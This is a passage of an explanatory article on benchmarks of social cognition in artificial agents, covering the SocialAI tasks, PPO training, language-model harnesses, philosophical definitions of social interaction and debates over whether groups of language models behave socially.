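# Benchmarks of Social Cognition in Artificial Agents, and Whether Groups of Language Models Behave Socially

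## Learning agents, language agents and how they are tested

Benchmarks of social cognition test whether artificial agents, programs that observe their surroundings and act on them, can understand others and work with them. One such test takes place in a room drawn as a grid, which holds a second character and two closed boxes, one with an apple inside. The agent turns to face the character. Once the two are looking at each other, the character walks to a square from which its gesture is unambiguous and points to a box. The agent gets the apple if it opens that box, but if it opens the other one, both boxes lock and the apple is lost for that round. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) built this room and many like it in *The SocialAI school*. They based the test on an experiment in which 14-month-old children followed an adult's pointing to a hidden toy. The preprint of the paper (Kovač,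 Portelas and colleagues, 2023) describes that experiment at more length.

Suppose the agent opens the right box. What else would one have to see before saying that it understood the pointing? A single correct choice is worth little, since half of all guesses are correct. A hundred in a row rule out luck, but they leave open a rule much thinner than understanding. The agent has no view of an arm and a finger. The program that runs the room describes the character to it as a short list of integers, and one of these gives the direction of the point relative to the agent. An agent could learn to go whichever way that number indicates and open whatever stands there, with no grasp that somebody is trying to tell it something. So a tester would want to take the character away and see the score fall, and then to replace the boxes with doors, at which the character never pointed during training,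 and see the agent follow the gesture anyway. (The agent that Kovač and colleagues trained did well with familiar objects and fell to guessing with doors.)

Researchers in this field study whether a single agent has the social skills to use what others do, know and want. They also study whether groups of agents driven by large language models, which are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a text, show social behaviour. The agents might influence one another and arrive at shared habits, or they might only produce writing that looks as if they did.

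The question about single agents is older than the one about groups. In the late 1990s, researchers in developmental robotics began to build what psychologists knew about infants into physical robots, and some called for machines with social intelligence. From about 2015, researchers in deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error, mostly had agents navigate and handle objects alone. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2021), in *SocialAI*, tried to connect the two traditions with a set of social tasks for deep reinforcement learning agents. Language models were developed to process text, but by 2023 researchers were also running them as agents. That year, Park and colleagues used them to simulate characters who organised a party, and the SocialAI school included both language models and reinforcement learning agents. By 2025, there was a literature on language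 models that reason, act and interact, which Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues reviewed in *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey*.

### Learning from reward

At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent receives an observation, picks an action, and gets back a new observation and sometimes a reward, which is a number. In the room with the boxes, the observation is the seven-by-seven patch of squares in front of the agent, plus everything anyone has said so far. The agent can turn, walk forward, operate the object in front of it, do nothing, or declare itself finished. It can also speak by filling one of four sentence templates with one of sixteen words, for example to say "Help, please". The agent gets a reward when it eats the apple, and the reward is smaller the more steps it took. The episode ends after 80 steps even if the agent has not eaten the apple.

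The agent's policy is the function that turns observations into a probability for each possible action. A neural network computes it, and training adjusts the network's parameters so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. This takes a lot of practice, and in the 2021 benchmark Kovač and colleagues gave every agent 30 million steps per task. Chance affects the network's starting values and the layout of each room, among other things, so two runs of the same program can produce quite different agents. Researchers therefore repeat the training with different random seeds, the numbers that fix those chance events, and report the average and spread of the results. The 2021 study used 16 seeds per condition, and the later pointing experiment used eight.

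Both studies trained their agents with PPO, short for proximal policy optimization, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced at OpenAI. PPO alternates between two phases. First the current policy acts for a while and the program records what happened. Then the program goes over that record several times and changes the policy: actions that turned out better than expected become more probable, and actions that turned out worse become less so. The danger lies in changing too much at once on the strength of one batch of experience, after which the agent may behave so badly that it gathers nothing useful to learn from. PPO guards against this through the quantity it maximises:

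$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(r_t\,\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, and the expectation is an average over the recorded steps. The ratio $r_t$ is the probability of the agent's action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The advantage $\hat A_t$ estimates how much better that action turned out than what the agent usually achieves in that situation. The constant ε is small, say 0.2.

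If an agent opened the box with probability 0.50 and the result was better than expected, the objective grows as training raises that probability to 0.60, then stops growing. If the result was worse than expected, there is no incentive to lower the probability below 0.40. When an update has moved a probability the wrong way, the minimum in the formula applies the full penalty, so the mistake gets corrected. Clipping removes the incentive for larger changes but does not prevent them. Its effect is still large. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that an untrained random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2. Without any limit the average was −0.39, pulled down by one task on which training left the agent far worse than random. PPO has remained in use longer than the early social benchmarks, and *Clipping-Free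 Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still presents its new way of training language models against the background of PPO.

PPO reinforces whatever brings the apple, and the other character is only a few more numbers in the network's input, so nothing in this procedure is social. If a shortcut that ignores the character earns enough reward, PPO will find and reinforce it. The reward is also rare, since an untrained agent wandering about seldom reaches an apple. For most of their experiments, Kovač and colleagues therefore added an exploration bonus, a small extra reward for meeting a variety of sights or words within an episode.

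### Turning a language model into an agent

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. It cannot take actions such as opening a box, and it retains nothing between calls. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) define a language agent as a model plus a harness, the ordinary code that assembles the model's input, interprets its output and calls the model again.

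The language agents in *The SocialAI school* need little code. A small routine translates the grid into sentences, for instance that a closed blue box is two steps ahead and one to the left. The harness then builds a prompt from a few complete example episodes that the researchers solved by hand, followed by the last three observations and actions of the current episode and the cue "Act:". The model continues the text by a few tokens (words or pieces of words). If the continuation contains "turn left", "turn right", "move forward" or "toggle", the program carries out that action. Otherwise, the agent stands still for that step. The harness adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again.

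Memory in such a system is text. A three-step window would soon drop something the other character said at the start, but in the worked examples every observation repeats the character's hint, the colour of the right box, so the agent never has to remember it. More elaborate harnesses compress the history, or store notes outside the model and fetch them when they seem relevant. The design of the harness can matter as much as the model, so test results of this sort reflect both. Van Duijn and colleagues cite GPT-4-turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, which reached about half the maximum score in the cooperative card game Hanabi when its harness made it reason about its partner's beliefs and check its own moves. Without those steps, its score almost collapsed.

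The two kinds of agent also differ in what they have learned before a test. A reinforcement-learning agent starts with no knowledge and learns only from its training environments, such as rooms containing apples. A language agent has already been trained on a vast amount of human writing, much of it about people pointing at things, asking for help and telling lies. Its parameters usually stay fixed during the test, and it learns the task from a handful of examples in its prompt. Its earlier training helps it learn quickly but makes its successes harder to interpret.

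To connect several language agents, the harness copies the output of one into the prompt of another. Code or instructions must also determine who acts when and on what input, which is called orchestration. In CAMEL, a system from 2023, two models receive complementary roles and a shared goal, such as a programming task, and work through it in conversation without a human in between. Other studies put agents into an open environment without assigned roles and observe what develops. Van Duijn and colleagues explain why the results of both approaches are hard to interpret. A small variation in one agent's message affects everything that follows, so runs differ widely. And if a group outperforms a single agent, the cause could be the collaboration, but it could equally be the wording of the role descriptions or the extra computation that several agents use.

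### What a test consists of

The ability these tests are meant to measure is usually called theory of mind or, more broadly, social competence. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, aims and knowledge to others and to use those attributions to predict their actions or choose one's own. Social competence is an ability to respond to others that carries over to new partners and situations. It differs from surface imitation, which produces output that looks social because it copies patterns from training data or instructions.

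A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, so that different systems can take the same test. In most early benchmarks, the other character is a scripted partner, which follows rules written by the designer. Scripted partners require few resources and behave the same way for every agent, which lets a researcher isolate one skill at a time. But because they never adapt, an agent may learn the script instead of learning to deal with a partner, and a test that uses only that script cannot show which it has learned.

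A raw score means little without a baseline, which is another system to compare it with. For social tests, the most informative baseline is often one that has no access to the partner. In one task of the 2021 benchmark, the agent had to leave a room by the correct one of four doors, and could find out which by questioning the characters present, one of whom lied. The PPO agent succeeded in 25% of episodes. Kovač and colleagues also tested a copy of the agent with the other characters deleted from its observations, and it succeeded equally often. Choosing a door at random would give the same success rate, so the agent had evidently learned to walk to a door and ignore the characters.

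That 25% is the chance level, the score that guessing would earn. The chance level depends on which choices are assumed to be random. When Kovač and colleagues gave language agents a room with two boxes and a character who named the colour of the right one, a program that chose every movement at random succeeded in 5% of episodes. A program that could walk to a box and open it, but chose the box by coin toss, would succeed in 50%. Only a score above 50% is evidence that the agent used the hint. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 5%, but this may mostly reflect difficulty moving around the more crowded room rather than a social failure, since it had scored 90% in a room with one box and no hint. GPT-4, the strongest model in that comparison, scored 75%. With only 20 episodes, choosing boxes by coin toss would produce a score at least that high about one time in fifty, so the result is decent but not overwhelming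 evidence, and it concerns a model from 2023.

The remaining safeguard is the held-out test, which uses situations the agent did not meet in training. This is easy with a reinforcement-learning agent, because the experimenter controls everything the agent experiences and can, for example, keep all rooms with two doors out of training. It is much harder with a language agent, because the model's training text may already contain the test or an account of how people usually answer it, so a correct answer may come from memory. Testers can reword a familiar problem or change one detail so that the usual answer becomes wrong, but van Duijn and colleagues point out that this only narrows the range of explanations and that the evidence remains indirect.

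## What makes an exchange between agents social

In the room with the two boxes, the agent looks at the character, the character points, and the agent opens a box. Each responds to the other, although the character only follows a few fixed rules. Sociologists, computer scientists and cognitive scientists have defined social interaction differently, so whether this exchange counts as one depends on the definition. The answers differ even more for a dozen language models working on one task.

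### Definitions that start from the individual

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic definition of social action in *Economy and Society* (1922). He used "action" only for behaviour that means something to the person doing it, and he called an action social if that person takes the behaviour of others into account and lets it guide what they do. In his example, an accidental collision between two cyclists is a mere event, but their attempts to avoid each other are social actions, and so is the quarrel that follows. People who all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain are not acting socially, because they are responding to the rain and not to one another. The other person need not respond or even notice, so someone who crosses the street to avoid a neighbour has acted socially even if the neighbour was looking at a phone. Weber attributed such action only to individuals,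 but *The Ontology of Social Agency* (Stoutland, 2008) argues that groups can also be agents in this sense.

In 1995 Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings listed four properties that make a program an agent. It runs without direct human intervention (autonomy), perceives its surroundings and responds in time (reactivity), takes the initiative in pursuing goals (proactiveness), and interacts with other agents or people through some communication language (social ability). They called this the weak notion of agency and reserved mental terms such as belief and intention for a stronger one. Two programs that exchange well-formed requests already have social ability in the weak sense. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025), a NeurIPS position paper that Wooldridge co-wrote, starts from the same properties but defines social ability much more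 strictly. In its definition, a social agent can understand and reason about the goals of other agents, negotiate with those agents and enlist their cooperation. Much of the dispute about language agents arises because people use different definitions of social ability.

*Modeling Social Action for AI Agents* (Castelfranchi, 1997) distinguishes two grades of social action, both of which arise because agents in a common world interfere with and depend on one another. Weak social action is based on beliefs about another agent's mind, as when a driver brakes on seeing that a pedestrian means to cross. Strong social action is based on goals about what the other agent thinks and does. For example, a driver who waves the pedestrian across wants to change what the pedestrian believes and does. Cooperation combines goal delegation, in which one agent counts on another to achieve something, with goal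 adoption, in which the other takes on that goal as its own. Castelfranchi holds that a group cooperates because its members have such goals about one another, and criticises the idea that it has a shared mind beyond theirs.

### A definition that starts from the interaction

De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher (2010), in *Can social interaction constitute social cognition?*, started instead from what happens between the participants. They belong to the enactive school of cognitive science, which sees cognition as something a living being does in its dealings with the world rather than the processing of representations inside its head. Fantasia, De Jaegher and Fasulo (2014), in *We can work it out*, quote their definition of a social interaction as a "co-regulated coupling between at least two autonomous agents" that meets two conditions. First, the participants influence each other's behaviour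 and adjust that influence as they go, so that the interaction becomes a self-sustaining organisation. Second, no participant loses its autonomy, although the interaction may widen or narrow what each can do.

Their standard illustration is two people meeting in a narrow corridor who both step to the same side, then both step to the other side, and so on. Each step is a sensible response to the other person's last step, but together the steps keep both people there, which neither wants. In this sense, an interaction can take on a life of its own. The second condition excludes cases like dragging somebody along by the arm. Fantasia and colleagues explain that if one participant loses all autonomy, the other is dealing with an object or a tool rather than a partner.

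Castelfranchi holds that important levels of coordination and cooperation need agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. He still argued in *Healing social sciences' psycho-phobia* (2015) that social theory needs mind-reading, the attribution of such states to others. Fantasia and colleagues object that this makes it hard to see how anyone ever learns to cooperate. Infants adjust their bodies when an adult is about to pick them up, and relax if the adult does not follow through, long before anyone would credit them with theories about other minds. If children learn to understand minds partly by doing things with others, such joint activity cannot require that understanding from the start.

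Schönherr (2016) is not persuaded. In Schönherr's view, enactivists have no plausible alternative account of what drives successful interactions, and the claim that interaction constitutes social cognition fails. The infant example does not quite settle the matter, because it concerns simple bodily routines. Castelfranchi could accept it and still maintain that making a promise or negotiating a price takes beliefs about what the other person wants. (Castelfranchi's own 1997 paper grants that minds are not enough, and that agents also cooperate through structures of dependence they may be unaware of.)

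Castelfranchi (2014) also offers a position in between in *Minds as social institutions*, writing that people "wear" a mind when they play a role. A customer assumes that the cashier wants to be paid and believes the price on the label. The cashier may be working by routine and thinking about something else, but the sale goes through because both behave as if the expected beliefs and goals were there. Castelfranchi argues that this ascribed mind often matters for coordination, rather than the private one. An artificial agent could presumably take part in such exchanges whatever goes on inside it. But a partner that only wears a mind can stop acting as expected without warning, so a tester would still want to know how well the behaviour holds up outside the routine.

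The enactive definition does not require mind-reading, but it does require autonomy in a much stronger sense than Wooldridge and Jennings's. *Life and social cognition* (De Jaegher, 2010) describes an autonomous system as a network of processes that make one another possible under precarious conditions, so that the system must keep producing itself or cease to exist. Living cells are the classic example, although De Jaegher allows for others. A language model's parameters stay the same whether or not it does anything, and nothing in it breaks down if a conversation goes badly. Taken strictly, the second condition therefore rules out every agent in the benchmarks, however well it responds to others. *Participatory Sense-Making* (De Jaegher and Di Paolo, 2007) does not limit its account to humans or to language, but it does base that account on this notion of autonomy.

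Mutual regulation is the more useful part of the definition for testing artificial agents. Researchers can observe it without first deciding what is alive or what has beliefs, and an existing experiment isolates it.

### A partner and its shadow

Auvray, Lenay and Stewart (2009), in *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment*, asked how little sensory information a person needs to tell another person from an object. Lenay and Stewart (2012), in *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions*, describe the procedure in detail. Ten pairs of people took part, blindfolded and in separate rooms. Each participant used a mouse to move a four-pixel-wide cursor along a 600-pixel line whose ends joined to form a loop. Whenever the cursor touched something, small pins pressed against a finger on the participant's free hand. The pins were either up or down, so everything the cursor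 touched felt the same.

Participants could touch a fixed object, their partner's cursor, or a "mobile lure" that followed the partner's cursor at a constant distance of 50 pixels. When the two cursors met, both people felt the tap, but when someone touched the lure, the partner felt nothing. *Embodied Rationality Through Game Theoretic Glasses* compares meeting the partner's cursor to eye contact, and meeting the lure to looking at someone who is looking elsewhere. The participants knew that there was a moving object besides their partner, but not how it worked. Their task was to click whenever they thought they had met the partner.

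They did well. About 62% of clicks came when the two cursors were within 30 pixels of each other, a stretch that covers only a tenth of the line. Lenay and Stewart also sorted the clicks by what the participant had touched in the two seconds before, and compared them with how often each object had produced a tap at all:

| Object touched | Share of all taps | Share of clicks | Clicks relative to taps |
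|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's cursor | 52% | 66% | 1.26 |
| Partner's shadow | 15% | 23% | 1.51 |
| Fixed object | 33% | 11% | 0.33 |

In the last column, a tap from something that moved was about four times as likely to lead to a click as a tap from the fixed object, so people could tell moving things from fixed ones. But they were no more likely to click after touching the partner than after touching the shadow, so they could not tell those two apart. (The figure for the shadow was slightly higher, but with ten pairs and a wide spread between people, the difference probably means nothing.) They clicked on the partner more often because they met the partner more often.

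Participants explored by sweeping back and forth, reversing direction when they felt a tap to find the object again. When two cursors met, both people felt the tap and reversed, so they kept meeting. When someone touched the shadow, only that person turned back, while the partner moved on and took the shadow along. Contact therefore tended to last with a partner who could respond and to break off with the shadow. The interaction between the two searches solved the task, without either participant needing to recognise anything. It failed predictably when the partner was sweeping over an object 50 pixels away, because the shadow then swept back and forth over the other participant, who clicked on it.

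De Jaegher and colleagues claim that interaction can replace mechanisms in the individual, and this is a very clear example. Its implications for social understanding are less clear. Froese and Zapata-Fonseca (2017), in *Alignment in social interactions*, point out that two pendulum clocks can synchronize because each is affected by the other's sound, and that an audience can start clapping in unison. Both cases involve mutual influence, but it does not follow that anyone is aware of anyone else. Critics of the enactive view have asked whether a process that leaves both people's judgments unchanged should count as cognitive, or as social, at all.

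Froese and Zapata-Fonseca therefore add two requirements. The participants must be performing actions, which can succeed or fail, and not merely undergoing a physical process. They must also regulate the exchange together, doing something that neither could do without a responsive partner, such as taking turns. In a 2014 version of the experiment, Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami encouraged the pairs to work together. The pairs developed turn-taking, which was associated with both participants reporting that they had clearly sensed the other. *The Feeling Is Mutual* (2020) found that a clear impression of the other person was associated with the two recognising each other, but not with one person being right about the other.

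People can also learn to do individually what the original pairs managed only together. Lenay and Stewart gave each of the three objects its own sound and asked 20 participants to work out which sound belonged to the partner. The sounds were reassigned between sessions, so participants could not reuse earlier answers. In 60 of 80 two-minute sessions, the participant identified all three objects. By the fourth session, participants identified the partner 85% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from someone who had found the fixed object and guessed between the other two. In the last two sessions the shadow was a recording of the partner's earlier movements, and participants could still tell it from the live partner. Because each object kept its sound throughout a session, they could use how an encounter unfolded to learn which sound was the partner's.

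This matters for artificial agents in two ways. First, a pair's success does not show that either member understands the other. Second, the shadow is an unusually good control, because it keeps everything about the partner except the ability to respond. De Jaegher complains that research on social cognition mostly takes a "Rear Window approach", in which a passive individual observes others from a distance and tries to figure them out. The name comes from the Hitchcock film about a man who watches his neighbours through a window. A test in which a language model reads a story about two people and answers questions has the same form. Even if the model does very well, we do not learn how it behaves when one of the people can answer back.

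### Scripted, orchestrated and mutually responsive

Three terms help with the harder cases. Behaviour is scripted to the extent that somebody fixed it before the exchange began. It is orchestrated to the extent that a harness or instructions direct the exchange from outside. It is mutually responsive if each participant's next move would have been different had the other's last move been different. An exchange can have all three properties, and most systems mix them.

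The character in the room with the boxes is scripted, but it differs from the shadow because the agent's actions affect when the character points. Under Weber's or Castelfranchi's definition, the character performs no social action, since it neither means nor believes anything. The agent's action might still be social if the agent treats the pointing as somebody's behaviour. If the agent only follows a number towards a box, its action is no more social than using an umbrella among other people in the rain.

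Suppose a program asks a language model the same question forty times and returns the most common answer by majority vote. No copy of the model sees what another wrote, so removing one would leave the other thirty-nine answers unchanged. People sometimes describe the copies as a team of agents, but they are not social even under Wooldridge and Jennings's weak notion of agency, which requires agents at least to exchange messages. It would be different if each copy read the others' answers and could revise its own before the count.

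In a pipeline run by an orchestrator, one model might write a plan, a second turn the plan into code and a third test the code. If the work only moves forward, each model responds to the one before it but cannot affect it, which is the one-way relation between a participant and the shadow. If the tester's complaints go back to the programmer, and the programmer's revision changes what the tester looks at next, the two respond to each other, even though outside code set up the exchange. Chess players also respond to each other, although the rules determine whose turn it is.

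Orchestration removes some of the evidence of joint regulation. Turn-taking was the clearest sign of it in the experiments with people, because the participants had to work it out themselves. When a harness assigns each model its turn, the order comes from the harness. This is the usual arrangement. La Malfa and colleagues looked for research in which language agents act asynchronously and found only 22 works, although one reading list for the field already held more than 1,400 articles.

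Two models that chat freely, with no task or roles, come closer to interacting socially. Each reply depends on the other's last message, so they meet the condition of mutual dependence almost automatically. That condition may be too easy to meet, since a language model continues whatever text it receives and would even converse with a recording, at least until the recorded lines stopped fitting. Better evidence that the two regulate their exchange would be that they notice and repair a misunderstanding, or change the subject when the conversation goes stale. Reports of the opposite are common. CAMEL, in which two models work through a task by talking, reports that the models could swap roles by accident or get stuck in endless exchanges of messages. The second failure resembles the corridor case, because each message is a passable reply to the one before, yet together they prolong an exchange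 that serves neither agent's task. Two chatbots trapped in such a loop might count as interacting socially under the first enactive condition, which is a reason not to rely on that condition alone.

An agent that posts whatever its owner dictates is a tool in an exchange between the owner and the readers. A polling caller who reads from a script has a mind by any standard Castelfranchi could set, and the call is a social action in Weber's sense because the caller intends to get answers from the other person. But having a mind does not guarantee mutual responsiveness. If the caller reads the next line regardless of what the other person says, the exchange is hardly more responsive than a recording. Most callers do respond despite the script, by slowing down, repeating a question or skipping one that would now be tactless. The script narrows their autonomy without destroying it, which the enactive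 definition expressly permits.

Conversations between a person and a machine remain hard to classify on all these accounts. Strasser (2023) proposes a separate "AI-stance" for human-machine interactions that are more than tool use, but in which the machine does not meet the demanding conditions that philosophers set for a full agent. This category removes the pressure to classify a machine as either a tool or a full agent, but it does not establish which machines belong in it.

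### The argument that language agents lack native social behaviour

La Malfa and colleagues apply the demanding standard to current systems and conclude that language models fall short of it. They grant that the models are reactive, since they respond to changes in the prompt, and proactive, since they can split a task into steps and pursue them, but argue that the models lack "native" social behaviour. They base this argument on three observations about how people build these systems.

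One reason to doubt that exchanges between language models are social is that developers assign the models' roles, such as critic or project manager, through prompts or fine-tuning. In *Contemporary Agent Technology*, Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) list CAMEL, AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev among the systems that use fixed profiles written by people. This is good evidence against claiming that a division of labour has arisen among models when their prompts assigned it. But an assigned role doesn't fully determine how a model responds to others. Judges and nurses also have their roles defined in advance, and they still have to deal with the person in front of them.

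Gürcan and Challenger (2026), in *LLM-enabled Social Agents*, reverse the objection, arguing that most language agents have too little of a role rather than too much. They agree that fluent language does not amount to social behaviour, and define a social agent as one that enacts a role. A persona description spells out the role: its values, goals, responsibilities, relationships and commitments. Their proposal is conceptual, with no experiment to support it, and they say that a persona is not sufficient. Still, a role seems to count against an agent only if it also determines the agent's responses.

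Developers train language models to answer users' requests and not to interact with other models, so the models never practise cooperating or competing. La Malfa and colleagues cite a study in which agents that had trained together by reinforcement learning planned better than language models. They also cite a survey of failures in systems of several language models, in which 37% of the failures came from misalignment between the agents or from poor coordination. That figure is a share of the failures, not a failure rate. Without a comparison, such as with human teams given the same tasks, it does not show that the models are unusually bad at working together.

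"Alone" is also a debatable description. A model's training text contains many conversations, arguments and negotiations, and a user who asks for help is another agent. On this description, the training lacks a partner whose behaviour changes in response to the model's own while both are learning. La Malfa and colleagues themselves mention 2025 work that fine-tunes several models together, some of it by reinforcement learning. They consider fine-tuning insufficient and want cooperation and competition to be part of pre-training, but they have no experiment showing that it is necessary to include them at that stage.

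The premise that most models train alone has become weaker since La Malfa and colleagues wrote. In January 2026, Moonshot AI announced that it had used reinforcement learning to train its model Kimi K2.5 to divide a task among sub-agents that work in parallel. The sub-agents' parameters stayed frozen, so the model learned to delegate to helpers that were not learning to deal with it. This goes beyond training alone but falls short of what La Malfa and colleagues ask for. One model is weak evidence of how other developers train theirs, so most models may still have trained alone in 2026, but we can no longer safely assume that any particular model did.

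The third observation is that cooperation comes from the orchestrator. The models interact as a by-product of a workflow that passes one model's output to the next. In several cases, according to La Malfa and colleagues, this amounts to a way of pooling answers, such as a majority vote. The observation seems to be the best-supported part of their case, and it means that when such a system does well, the credit may belong to the person who designed the workflow. The models might still be able to cooperate without an orchestrator, but testing that would require removing it and observing what they do.

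La Malfa and colleagues support the claim about the models themselves by citing tests, most of them from 2023, on which language models failed to infer beliefs and intentions. They acknowledge that other researchers interpret the evidence differently, and call those researchers' arguments strong but mostly empirical. That reservation is odd, because whether a model can infer a belief is an empirical question.

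In their section on alternative views, they answer a different objection, that agents need no social training because simple orchestration is enough. They find this attitude in the frameworks that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have published, where developers lay out the workflow and each agent is a component that solves its part. People who hold this view accept that the cooperation comes from the workflow but don't consider that a problem. It may well not be a problem for a company that wants its software tested, but it is for a researcher who runs a hundred language agents in a simulated town to learn how groups behave.

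## Whether agents use what a partner shows them

An agent can use what another agent knows even if their exchange does not meet any definition of social interaction given so far. This narrower ability is also easier to test. A researcher gives another character information that the agent needs and cannot get elsewhere, then checks whether the agent does better than it would without the character. The seven tasks in SocialAI 1.0, a benchmark that Kovač and colleagues released in 2021, roughly follow this plan. In one of them, the room with four doors and a liar, the trained agent did no better than a copy that could not perceive the characters.

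### Skills for dealing with others

Kovač and colleagues took the skills they tested from developmental psychology and sorted them into three groups. One of these, intertwined multimodality, is the ability to combine speech, sight and movement in an order that isn't fixed in advance. In an ordinary instruction-following task, the agent always hears a command and then carries it out. But someone looking for the exit of an unfamiliar building has to decide whether to look around or ask, and may have to walk over to a person before asking.

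Theory of mind usually covers inferring others' intentions, for example that somebody is lying, and recognising that a belief is false. Kovač and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include imitating another's actions or goals.

Pragmatic frames are recurring patterns of interaction that give each move its meaning. The term goes back to the psychologist Jerome Bruner. A parent with a picture book points and says "Look, it's a dog", and a child who knows the frame can tell that the last word is the one to learn. On the next page, the child can learn "cat" from the same sentence pattern. A competent agent should learn such frames from experience, tell them apart, and notice when the frame changes. It should also understand both roles in a frame after playing only one.

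Kovač and colleagues also claim that social peers are not just complicated objects. They argue from affordances, which are what an object or event makes possible for whoever encounters it. A flat floor makes it possible to walk, and a person makes it possible to get directions, though perhaps only for someone who asks politely, and only when the person is in the mood. People have intentions, knowledge and feelings that change, and they can reciprocate. Kovač and colleagues infer that an agent most likely needs a different design to learn to deal with people than to learn to handle objects.

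### Seven tasks in small rooms

Each task takes place in a single room of at most eight by eight squares. As in the room with the two boxes, the agent sees only the seven-by-seven patch in front of it and speaks in templates, and all the characters follow scripts. It gets a reward only when it completes the task, and the amount depends on the number of steps t it has used out of the maximum allowed:

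$$r = 1 - 0.9\,\frac{t}{t_{\max}}$$

In TalkItOut, the agent has 100 steps to leave a room through the correct door. The room also contains a wizard and two guides, Jack and John, one honest and one lying. The guides differ in appearance only by their colours, which change between episodes, but each message includes the speaker's name. Suppose John is honest and the blue door is correct. Characters give directions only to an agent that has greeted them, so the agent walks up to the wizard and says "How are you?" It then asks where the exit is, and the wizard tells it to ask John. The agent greets each guide and asks for the exit. Jack sends it to the red door, then John sends it to the blue one. The agent walks to the blue door and says "Open sesame". Saying this at the red door would have ended the episode without a reward.

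An agent can also do this without the wizard by repeating its question. The liar picks a wrong door afresh each time, so it will soon contradict itself. If it is equally likely to pick any of the three wrong doors, two answers will differ two-thirds of the time.

CoinThief starts with a thief in a square next to the agent and six coins scattered around the room. The thief demands all the agent's coins. The agent answers with a number from zero to six, and gets the reward only if that number equals the number of coins the thief has seen. The thief sees a five-by-five patch, which is smaller than the agent's. The thief first faces the agent and then looks to the left or right, so the agent has to combine the two views. If the thief sees two coins in the first view and one more in the second, the right answer is three. The agent may turn on the spot, but a step forward ends the episode.

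Kovač and colleagues describe this as a test of false belief, since the thief is wrong about how many coins there are. But to succeed, the agent only has to work out what the thief sees, which is simpler than attributing a belief to the thief.

The remaining tasks are easier to describe:

- **Dance.** A character performs three random moves, some of them with a spoken phrase, and tells the agent to repeat them.
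- **ShowMe.** One of three switches unlocks the exit. Once the agent makes eye contact, the character presses the right switch and leaves, and the room resets. A pressed switch looks no different from the others, so the agent has to watch where the character goes. It gets one try.
- **DiverseExit.** A single character knows which of four doors is right. It belongs to one of twelve types, each of which answers only if the agent approaches it in a particular way, for example from a distance and with eye contact, or standing next to it and poking it. A wrong approach silences the character for the rest of the episode.
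- **Help.** Two participants stand on opposite sides of a strip of lava. One wants to leave by either of two doors, and the other has the switches that unlock them. The agent trains in the first role, and the test puts it in the second.
- **SocialEnv.** Each episode is one of the six other tasks, drawn at random, and the agent has to work out which.

### What the agents learned

Kovač and colleagues trained each agent in 16 separate runs of 30 million steps, then tested every run on the same 500 rooms. They compared PPO without an exploration bonus, PPO with one, and "Unsocial" PPO, which receives nothing from the characters. The table gives the average share of episodes that each agent solved.

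| Task | PPO | PPO with bonus | Unsocial PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TalkItOut | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Dance | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| CoinThief | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| DiverseExit | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| ShowMe | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Help (untrained role) | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| SocialEnv | 0.06 | 0.08 | not tested |

In TalkItOut and DiverseExit, PPO agents learn to ignore the characters and succeed in 25% of episodes, although asking for help would earn more reward. The right door changes at random between episodes, so always taking the nearest door works as well as always taking the red one. An agent that reaches a random door in ten steps earns 0.91 when the door is right, or about 0.23 per episode on average. One that spends 50 steps on questions and always finds the exit earns 0.55. But PPO only reinforces behaviour that has already been rewarded, and an untrained agent is much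 more likely to find the right door and password by chance than to complete the whole sequence of greetings and questions.

DiverseExit is worse in this respect. An agent that already knew how to follow directions but approached the characters in random ways would get directions one time in twelve and guess otherwise. Its success rate would rise from 25% to only 31%, and the extra steps would offset some of that gain.

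Matching the Unsocial agent means different things in different tasks. In ShowMe, an agent gets nothing if it leaves before the character does, so a lucky guess at the switch is not enough to score. All three agents scored zero, which shows that they never learned the task but is little evidence of whether they would have used the demonstration if they had made more progress.

In Help, the agents mastered the role they trained in almost perfectly in under two million steps. In the other role they behaved as if nothing had changed, and occasionally hit the right switch by accident. That is a demanding test, since nothing had ever rewarded them for pressing a switch. (In their later SocialAI school, Kovač and colleagues instead measured how fast an agent learns its partner's role.)

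In CoinThief, the Unsocial agent's 38% is a better baseline for the 45% score than the one-in-seven chance level. The Unsocial agent could not see the thief, and it presumably beat chance because the thief always stands next to the agent and so tends to see the coins nearby. The other agents gained only seven to nine points by perceiving the thief, but with 16 runs per condition and the spread that Kovač and colleagues report, that gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. Their summary that the agents essentially failed on all the tasks fairly describes the scores, but in CoinThief the agents did use something about their partner.

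A related task in the SocialAI school supports this. An agent has to eat an apple while another character is not looking. The task is based on an experiment in which a subordinate chimpanzee took food only if a dominant one could not see it. A PPO agent with an exploration bonus did better than a copy that could not perceive the character, both in an open room and in one with obstacles, but it did worse than an agent alone in the room. The gap with the lone agent is hard to interpret, because even a perfect agent would fail if the character stared at the apple for a whole episode.

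### Taking out one difficulty at a time

An agent can fail a social task because it cannot count, remember or find its way, so a low score alone does not show that the social part caused the failure. Kovač and colleagues therefore simplified some of the tasks by removing one difficulty and keeping the others.

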